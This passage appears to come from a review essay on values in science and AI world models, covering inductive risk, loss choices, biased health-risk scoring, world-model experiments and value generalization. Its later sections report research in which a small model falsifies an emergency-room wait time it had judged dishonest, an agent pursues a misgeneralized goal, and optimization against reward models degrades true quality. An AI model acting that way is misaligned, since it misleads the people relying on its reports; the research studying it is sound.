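Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answers that scientists shouldn't accept that kind of hypothesis either, but he considers the objection one of the strongest against the probabilistic view. It has less force against a trained forecaster, which outputs 0.7 without a further judgement that 0.7 is certain enough. It does apply to developers who announce that the forecasts are reliable, because they have to decide how much testing is enough.

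### Judgements in the labels

Jeffrey's division of labour works best if the evidence is free of value judgements when the scientist receives it. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that it often isn't, using the example of research on whether dioxins cause cancer. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats one of three doses of dioxin for two years, with 50 female rats at each dose. Pathologists then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results.

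Pathologists classified the same slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 had new standards meant to make classification clearer. They still disagreed, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

A pathologist studying dioxin's effects on rats will miss some cancers if they call every borderline liver growth harmless, and the resulting rules may be too loose to protect the public. Calling every such growth malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for rules it didn't need. Douglas argues that pathologists who can't tell which answer is right should weigh these consequences. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help, because a consistent habit would then affect treated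 and untreated rats alike. But most of the borderline growths were in livers from the two higher doses, where visible poisoning could reveal that the rats had been treated.

A network trained with the pathologists' labels as ground truth could reach a very low loss by learning one group's policy on borderline cases. No one could tell from the loss that the policy was a choice.

A follower of Jeffrey could treat each label as evidence of what a pathologist said, and work out the chance of cancer given that pathologist's habits. This is much like Lang and Forré's method of allowing for evaluators' mistakes. It works if we know how often each habit leads to error, but nobody could measure that for the borderline growths because there was no better test to compare the labels with.

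The study also did not settle whether low doses cause cancer. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more cancer than untreated rats. Dioxin may be harmless below some threshold, or the study may have been too small to detect the harm, since an extra 1% risk would add only half a case among 50 rats on average. Countries that assumed a threshold set their acceptable levels about 100 times as high as countries that did not. More evidence could narrow this gap, though even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. Until then, regulators have to decide whether they would rather risk allowing harmful doses or restricting harmless ones.

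### What a model is built to get right

*Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) describes another way values influence models, one that would remain even if everyone considered false alarms and missed dangers equally bad. Ideally, scientists would calculate the probability of a hypothesis from the new evidence and everything else they know. For something as complicated as the weather they can't, so they replace part of their knowledge with a simplified computer model. Every such model distorts something, and its builders work hardest to remove the distortions that affect the results they care about most.

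A German weather agency might prioritize rainfall in Germany, for example. This wouldn't push its forecast of rain in Hamburg up or down, so it isn't wishful thinking. But if people in some African countries have only forecasts from North American and European models whose developers don't prioritize rainfall there, they may get less warning of floods. Categories can have similar effects. An ecosystem model that lumps several species together can't predict how a policy will affect any one of them, which matters a great deal to people who eat that species.

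Scientists can't easily correct for these priorities afterwards. Modellers often add new parts that compensate for errors in older ones, so improving an old part can make the forecasts worse. After many years, there may be nobody who knows which early choices still affect the results. Agreement between models is only limited reassurance, because their builders may have shared priorities.

But the weather forecasts can still be checked against the actual weather. Rain gauges in the neglected countries would show how bad the forecasts were. Whether anyone improves them depends on which countries' forecasts the developers think are worth the effort.

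### Hedging until the doubt is gone

According to the value-free ideal, moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) supports this partly on democratic grounds: a handful of experts shouldn't settle a society's goals by building them into their findings. Betz grants that experts who give a firm yes or no under uncertainty must make choices that the evidence doesn't determine. But they can instead give a range, or report what follows under each of several assumptions. If the hedged claim is still doubtful, they can weaken it until it is as well established as the claim that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia.

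Betz's main example is guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It distinguishes six levels of understanding and recommends a kind of statement for each. Scientists should report a full probability distribution if they have one, and say so if they barely understand a process.

Douglas has objected that someone must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that a weak enough statement leaves no doubt that matters in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the IPCC is a poor example because it still has to translate its claims for its readers. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to report. The IPCC uses "likely" for probabilities above 66%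 and "very likely" for those above 90%. A scientist who thinks the probability is between 85% and 95% has to pick one of these terms, and may reasonably ask which would mislead people more dangerously.

Betz seems right that careful hedging removes many value judgements, but it also removes information. The claim that anything could happen is certainly true but useless. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day avoids many difficult choices by being uninformative. Someone still has to decide what to describe and how much detail to attempt.

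Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends the ideal of value-free science. He argues that if we let values help justify a hypothesis, we would have to accept as legitimate some of the practices that contributed to the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the work. This is a good reason to keep values out where we can, but it doesn't show that we always can.

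Another response is to let users supply the values and scientists apply them. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2025) argues that values can't in practice be packaged and passed back and forth like this. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have explored having the people affected take part directly in a modeller's decisions. This might work for a model of one fishery, but it is hard to see how participants would be chosen for a language model with hundreds of millions of users.

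### One set of beliefs, three forecasts

The developers of a predictive model make these choices more exactly. They choose a target to predict, such as deaths or hospital bills. They choose categories, as the pathologists did, and data, which may cover some people much better than others. They also choose a loss function and influence what the model learns with its limited capacity.

The loss can change a forecast even when nobody disagrees about the facts. Suppose a hospital needs to know how many extra beds it will need tomorrow, and everyone agrees that 0, 10 and 50 are equally likely. The best single forecast depends on how we count errors:

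| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Average cost if each missing bed counts three times as much as each spare one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 567 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| 20 | 467 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 50 | 1,367 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Squared error gives 20, the mean, because it penalises large misses heavily. Absolute error gives 10, the middle value. The last column gives 50, because turning patients away is worse than leaving beds empty. A developer who picks squared error out of habit has still decided how bad one large miss is compared with several small ones.

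Jeffrey's answer works here because if the model reports all three probabilities, each user can calculate the forecast that suits them. The choice of loss matters when the model has to reduce these probabilities to one number, which software often requires.

### Whether log loss is neutral

Fornasiere and colleagues, the designers of Scientist AI, use a classifier to explain what they mean by a preference. The classifier has no preference when it is trained with ordinary log loss, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. Developers give it a preference if they double the weight on one class.

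Suppose the classifier looks for fraudulent payments, and a certain kind of payment has a chance p of being fraudulent. With double weight on fraud, the expected loss of a forecast x is

−2p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x),

and this is lowest at x = 2p/(1 + p). If the true chance is 30%, the classifier will say 46%. This is a preference about mistakes, and doesn't by itself make the classifier favour a world with more fraud. It is also easy to undo. Anyone who knows about the weight can recover the true chance as x/(2 − x).

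Ordinary log loss would give the same 46% if every fraud appeared twice in the training data. This could happen unintentionally, for instance if a bank keeps better records of payments that turn out to be fraudulent. So a model trained with an unweighted loss can still be weighted by its data, and that is harder to undo than a weight written in the code.

A model with enough data and capacity can learn the right probability for each situation, and then it doesn't matter how often each situation appears. With limited capacity it matters a lot. Suppose rain falls on 80% of days in one town and 20% in another, and a tiny model can store only one forecast for both. Log loss then favours whichever town supplies more of the data:

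| Share of data from the wet town | Best single forecast | Extra loss in the wet town | Extra loss in the dry town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 26% | 0.64 | 0.01 |

The extra loss is how much worse the shared forecast does than the town's true probability would. Log loss doesn't bias the forecast for a single town, but any average over towns involves a judgement about how much each town matters. Counting every record equally gives the most weight to the towns with the most records.

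Real models are far larger, but they face the same trade-off. Standard training penalises a language model no more for getting a digit wrong in a drug dose than for missing an equally surprising adjective in a film review. Larger models have to sacrifice less, so this source of value judgements should matter less as models grow. It will probably last longest for rare subjects and for people about whom little has been written.

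### Predicting costs instead of illness

Value judgements about the target can do more damage, because extra capacity doesn't reduce them. The best-known case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who need extra help. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. Outsiders can rarely look inside this kind of software, but the audit drew on the software's scores, the data behind them, its objective and the patients' health records.

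The software gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care, while doctors helped decide about those from the 55th to the 96th, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The audit covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The researchers compared the number of chronic illnesses in Black and white patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. Among those with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

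The software predicted the cost of a patient's care. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on white patients who are equally ill. Black and white patients with equal spending could also differ in need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of the spending on Black patients went to interventions such as emergency visits for diabetes complications.

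NIHCM's *Research Insights* describes how the researchers measured the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients who would receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new predictors that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with them on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

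The original software predicted costs reasonably well, so ordinary feedback didn't expose the problem. Another million patients' bills would have made its forecasts more accurate but left the bias in place. Deciding that illness mattered more than spending was a value judgement, but once the researchers had made it, they could use medical records to measure how far off the scores were and whether a new target had helped.

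Even the better target, the number of active conditions, contains value judgements. It gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as severe heart failure. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones extra care would help most, and a programme with limited places might reasonably choose either group.

### Models that serve one purpose

In one branch of machine learning, developers deliberately define a model's accuracy by what it is for. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan. It could learn to predict everything it will see next, but in a video game it might then waste capacity on drifting clouds. In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed a standard called value equivalence, where "value" has the engineers' sense of an estimate of future reward. A model meets the standard if, for every policy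 and every value function in some chosen set, it gives the same expected result as the real environment for

immediate reward + γ × value of the next state,

where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose a delivery robot is waiting to cross a road. There is a 30% chance that a red car will arrive next, a 20% chance that a blue car will, and a 50% chance that the road will stay empty. The robot loses 10 points if either car arrives, so its expected score is −5. A model that assigns a 50% chance to a red car and no chance to a blue one also gives −5. That model is perfect for this robot's purposes, even though it describes the traffic badly and its log loss would be infinite as soon as a blue car appeared.

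Now suppose the robot also has to meet a blue taxi, which is worth 5 points. The true expected gain is 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, but the model predicts zero. The model has become inaccurate although the traffic has not changed.

Grimm and colleagues proved that fewer models count as value equivalent as the sets of policies and value functions grow. If the sets include every possible policy and value function, only a model that matches the real environment qualifies. In their experiments, when capacity was limited, models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible. MuZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games at a very high level, uses a model of this kind, which its developers never trained to reproduce the board or the screen.

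If a robot's reward leaves out pedestrians, a world model trained only to help the robot earn that reward may leave them out too. Even if the robot reported everything in its model accurately, its developers would not learn what a plan would do to pedestrians, and they would lose one of the best ways to notice that the reward was wrong. Language models have less of this problem because they learn to predict text about nearly everything people care about.

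### Whether values choose the questions or the answers

Henschen points out in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk* that many theorists agree that values influence how scientists justify their claims. They disagree about whether this influence is unavoidable. On a strong reading of the objection, no value-free model can exist. On a weak reading, values determine which questions scientists ask, but the answers still depend on what the world is like.

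Most of the cases above fit the weak reading. The three bed forecasts rest on the same probabilities, and the health software gave a fairly good answer to the wrong question. The result about value equivalence even describes a value-free model, one that gives right answers whatever it is used for. Such a model is possible in principle, but nobody can build one for anything complicated, and any model that falls short of it must get some particular things wrong.

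The strong reading is roughly true of the models people actually build, but how true it is depends on how much evidence and capacity they have. Missing evidence forced the choice about low doses of dioxin, and limited capacity forces the choice between the two towns. More data and computing power reduce both problems. The weak reading is too generous in one respect, because priorities affect the answers a model gives as well as the questions it is built to address. If someone asks about a topic the developers neglected, the model will still answer, and a bad answer may look no different from the others.

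Facts still don't depend on preferences. Caring about Hamburg doesn't change how much rain falls there, and a forecaster who lets hopes affect the numbers will still score worse. But the objection shows that outcomes correct a model only relative to a target and don't correct the choice of target. Part of the difficulty of specifying values is therefore also a difficulty in building a useful world model, and counting it only as a difficulty with values makes world models look easier than they are.

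Fornasiere and colleagues accept that human science is "rightly situated", meaning that it is right for scientists' interests to shape the questions they ask. They still want a disinterested machine, because they aren't sure that AI can handle the responsibility that comes with having interests. But people will still have to choose the machine's data and size, and those choices will determine what it learns well or badly.

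## Experiments on whether accurate prediction means an accurate world model

A network can reach a low loss by learning how its world works or by learning shortcuts that happen to fit the training data. Researchers can most easily tell which it has done in small artificial worlds, where they know the true structure, such as a street map or a law of motion, and can compare it with what the network learned.

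### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The networks never saw a map. The start and end points came from real taxi records, and the researchers generated the routes between them as shortest paths, shortest paths with noise to imitate traffic, or random walks.

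All three networks did well by the usual measure. The turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

This measure can be very lenient. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move, although it keeps no record of the board. Vafa and colleagues added stricter tests. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different situations, and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some of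 the network's turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns forced | Valid trips, 75% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The researchers then drew the map implied by thousands of trips from the random-walk network. It contained streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the network's error rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional random errors could not explain the network's map.

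### A good map and a poor sense of place

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the network's internal activity when the taxi was there. To check that the network used this information, they replaced its internal code for the taxi's location with the code for another intersection. The network then usually chose the turn that was right for the new location.

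The network's main fault was losing track of its location. It stores the codes for about 4,500 intersections in overlapping form, so when the signal for the true location weakens, the code for another intersection can take over and lead to a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happens mostly in situations that were rare in training, such as being far from the destination after many moves. The network can also fail the compression test without losing track of its location. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network had located both routes correctly in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

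This is good evidence that strange behaviour can come from a system with an accurate map, but only for the random-walk network. In the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read out only 12.7% of intersections. The 2024 study had read the current location from that network for 91% of examples, so the two methods give different estimates of how much the network encoded. It performed very badly under detours, which suggests that whatever it encoded was of little use off the shortest route.

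Both networks almost perfectly predicted the kind of data they were trained on. The random-walk network had far more training data, but its data also included what happens after an unnecessary turn, which shortest paths never contain. A low loss on shortest paths was therefore weak evidence that a network had learned the rest of the city.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned why planets move as they do. Kepler could predict orbits by fitting ellipses, but Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

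The researchers tested this with an inductive bias probe, in which they give a network a few examples of a new task and examine how it generalizes from them. Their simplest case is a counter that moves left and right along five squares. They labelled each square 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and used it to label new sequences. If the network has learned to track the counter's position, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square. Repeating this with many random labellings shows which situations the network treats as alike.

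For the orbits, the new tasks were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine a planet's motion. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force of gravity, which Newton's law makes proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best matched the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which would mean that a planet's distance from its sun makes no difference. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

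The further training may have damaged knowledge that the network already had. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the test on our solar system and compared further training with a probe, which leaves the network unchanged. For Jupiter, the retrained network's answers correlated with the truth at about −0.9, and the probe's at above 0.85. The probe did worse on Venus and Uranus. Probes can also mislead, because some of the knowledge may be in the probe instead of the network.

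*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without giving the network any indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Liu and colleagues instead entered positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to teach the network to recover from small errors. Their network then learned the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly, but still represented the force only roughly. It represented the force accurately once they limited its input to the last two positions, which are enough to give a planet's location and velocity.

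However, the network with the longer history made better predictions, so lower loss favoured Kepler's account, and the researchers had to restrict the network to get Newton's. The Keplerian network seems right about planets, which do move in ellipses. It might fail for a spacecraft firing its engine, but training on undisturbed orbits would not penalise that failure. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to do better in such cases, but this is speculation.

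### Accurate on average and wrong near obstacles

A world model can also be accurate on average but fail where errors are costly. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, studied a simulated robot crossing a ten-metre square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot senses distances with 32 laser beams. At each step, a planner generates 50 possible sequences of actions, uses a learned world model to predict the next ten steps of each, and picks the one with the lowest cost:

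distance from the goal at the end + λ × estimated risk.

Wang first set the risk term aside and compared four world models trained on the same 200 runs.

| World model | Prediction error | Runs ending in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a compressed internal state | 0.72 | 12% |
| Three networks averaged | 0.90 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Single network with no built-in physics | 1.47 | 14% |

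The least accurate model had twice the error of the most accurate one, but the robot collided about as often when using either. It collided far more often when using the averaged networks than with any other model, although they were the second most accurate.

Wang then kept the world model and planner fixed and changed only the estimate of risk. Engineers often estimate risk from the model's uncertainty, measured by how much several networks disagree about what will happen next. The robot collided in 26% of runs with no penalty on uncertainty and in 34% with a strong penalty. Uncertainty was highest where sensor readings were ambiguous or training data were scarce, and its correlation with closeness to a collision was below 0.15. Avoiding uncertainty sent the robot towards places that were easy to predict, including some close to obstacles.

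Given one dangerous and one safe state, a small network trained on records of past collisions rated the dangerous one as riskier 97% of the time, compared with 60% for the uncertainty measure. Using the network's ratings as the penalty cut collisions to 14%. Penalising paths predicted to pass close to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%.

The distances in that last result came from the same world model, so the model already held most of the information needed to avoid collisions, but the planner had been using the wrong part of it. A general accuracy score would not have shown this, a problem that work on value equivalence tries to address. As with the health-care software, someone had to choose the right target before records of outcomes could help.

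The experiment is small, and Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't see everything and where penalties jump suddenly, as they do in a crash. In smoother, fully visible environments, better predictions lead to better plans, and penalising uncertainty makes more sense.

### Why capable agents need a world model

The strongest argument on the other side is a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). It shows that if an agent can pursue many different goals in a single environment, anyone who can observe its choices can work out how that environment behaves. The earlier result by Richens and Everitt was about systems that cope with changes to their environment.

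Suppose a door sometimes opens when a robot pushes it. Before pushing it 100 times, the robot must press one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely result, so if it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 70, the door must open on roughly 70% of pushes. The robot could not choose well without information equivalent to this probability, even if it has never stated it.

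In general, suppose an agent can handle goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered estimate of a probability P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the estimated probability of an event with a 50% chance is off by at most 5.3 percentage points. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

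The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With the same n and δ, the limit for an event with a one in 1,000 chance is about 0.33 percentage points, more than three times the chance itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still count as highly competent. Rare events include many of the accidents people most want a system to foresee.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead, because they can choose perfectly without their choices revealing any probabilities. These limits help reconcile the theorem with the taxi results, since the shortest-path network could not reach its destination after detours and so lacked the general competence that, according to the theorem, requires a world model.

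The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes both assumptions, although the model recovered from a randomised agent is less accurate. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) assumes only that the agent is competent on average over a set of tasks, and concludes that it has a partial model of what those tasks involve.

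These results support half of the claimed asymmetry, because they show that broad competence requires knowledge of the world. Like Richens and Everitt's result, they don't guarantee that the agent has the right goal.

### Larger models and further feedback

The toy experiments refute the general claim that near-perfect prediction guarantees a correct world model. They can't show how often large language models have similar faults, since those models are trained on physics textbooks as well as lists of positions. In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three leading models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates and ten values of the force on it, with no hint that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the remaining values were poor. Their training data surely included Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

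*Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven newer models gave consistent probabilities. The chance of an event should equal the average of its chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is. Four models kept breaking this rule when the researchers reworded the questions, though one of them, a GPT model, broke it only slightly. Inconsistent probabilities can't all be right, so these four models' stated beliefs contain errors. But faulty outputs don't establish that the knowledge inside a model is equally faulty, as the taxi network showed.

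Further feedback has partly repaired several of these faults. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random-walk data for six passes instead of one. A network trained in the ordinary way then scored 65% on compression, and 85% of its trips stayed valid when random legal turns replaced 75% of its choices. The 2024 network had scored 50% and 74%. A network also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 71% and 95%. All the 2025 networks scored 100% on legal next turns, so that test could no longer distinguish between them.

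Beckmann and colleagues repaired the original network more directly, by strengthening its signal for the taxi's true location after every move. This raised its success on detours from 63% to 72%, but they had to know the taxi's location to do it.

A related problem is that robot world models can predict success for actions that would fail, because developers often discard failed attempts from the training data. In an example from *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a small change to a robot arm's actions made it fail in reality, but its world model still predicted something that looked like success. *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) found similar imagined successes and added 8,000 failed attempts to the training data. This narrowed the gap between imagined and real outcomes, but the average success rate of robot policies trained inside the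 model rose only from 17.3% to 18.5%, within the variation between runs. Correcting a model while it operates can help more. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) used the differences between predictions and live observations to adjust later predictions, which cut prediction error by up to 76.4% in unfamiliar conditions.

These repairs fit the view that reality corrects world models if the system reaches the situations where it is wrong and someone records the results. Training on more shortest paths would have helped the taxi network little, and training on more undisturbed orbits would only have made the ellipses fit better.

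## Experiments on whether trained values carry over to new situations

A system can know what people value without acting on it, so experiments on trained values have to measure both its knowledge and its behavior. They also have to test the system in situations it wasn't trained on, because almost any system trained for long enough behaves well on its training cases.

### Knowing what people approve of

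Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested knowledge of ordinary manners. They paired 37 behaviours with 15 places, which gave 555 combinations such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that 555 Americans had given each combination for appropriateness, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the Americans did. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7% of the Americans, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%.

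The comparison was a little uneven, since the models were guessing the average rating and the people were giving their own. The models also shared some of their errors. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, while people rated it 6.4. A second model asked to check the first would often miss a mistake that both make.

Moral dilemmas are harder to score. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the criteria that a good analysis of each dilemma should meet, and the answers of three leading models scored only about 70%. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked the models to write such lists themselves, and the models' lists contained 84% to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores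 by 18 points on average, so the low scores were partly due to flawed criteria.

Models probably know more about ethics than their answers show. But a model can do well at writing a list by including everything, and even a very small one, LLaMA 3.2 3B, reached 81%. The exercise tests whether a model can think of the relevant considerations, and is a much weaker test of how well it weighs them.

Averages also hide disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that models reproduced the spread of opinion poorly where people disagreed. The models relied on a narrower set of values than people did, although prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. So models represent human values worst in disputed cases, where a developer writing a specification most needs help.

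### Acting against a stated judgement

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 47 people fill in a questionnaire about values such as security, tradition and benevolence, then choose between courses of action in dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between stated priorities and choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire, because rewording the instructions changed the models' questionnaire scores nearly four times as much as it changed their choices.

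*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cleaner test, which compares a model's judgement and action in the same situation. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. A figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose the honest figure. When told in a separate conversation that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

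In 19% of the scenarios that tempted it, the model usually chose an option it had judged wrong. This share fell to 10% when the researcher removed the pressure and rose to 58% when the instructions told the model to commit the violation. The study kept only scenarios that had produced violations, so the 19% does not measure how often the model acts against its own judgments in general. The difference between 19% and 10% is also borderline statistically significant, although a finer measure, based on the probability the model gave each option, showed the effect more clearly.

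The study's comparison of training methods is more informative. Meta and the research institute Ai2 had each finished training the same underlying model, Llama 3.1, using different methods. The test found the gap between judgement and action in Meta's version but detected none in Ai2's. The first phase of training, which supplies most of a model's knowledge, therefore doesn't determine whether the model will act on what it knows.

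When the two models whose actions had differed from their own judgements reasoned about the stakes before acting, their actions moved closer to those judgements. But OLMo-3 moved towards the written rule even in scenarios where following it harmed someone who wasn't present. Reasoning seems to have strengthened its respect for rules more than its concern for people, and in most of the scenarios both lead to the same action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents.

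### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a system that keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal is older and much simpler. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

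The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which an agent in a new situation does nothing sensible.

The score alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of the new levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% a baseline agent got.

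The reward in this experiment was specified correctly, since it rewarded the agent for getting coins and never for reaching the end. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent learned the one that was apparently easier to learn. The same thing happened with other ambiguities. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape.

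Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This resembles the taxi networks, which handled detours only if their training routes had included unnecessary turns. In both cases, somebody had to know which variation the training lacked. That is easy with a coin but much harder with a trait such as honesty, which may coincide with pleasing the user in thousands of different ways.

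### When training chases a learned score

Reward models fail in a different way, when a system optimises their scores too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

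The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the system generated n answers and kept the one that the reward model liked best, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the system's choice of answers has moved from where it started. The constant α is the rate of improvement at the beginning, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors take over. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Here d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if picking the best of 20 answers gave the highest gold score, picking the best of about 9,700 would be no better than taking the first answer that came. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

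Every label favored the answer that the gold model scored higher, so none of the labels was a mistake. Learned rewards can fail because raters are fooled, but this experiment had no such raters and the gold score still fell. The search for high scores itself causes distribution shift, because it moves the system towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

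*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

How much do extra comparisons help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

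√(min{log M, K}),

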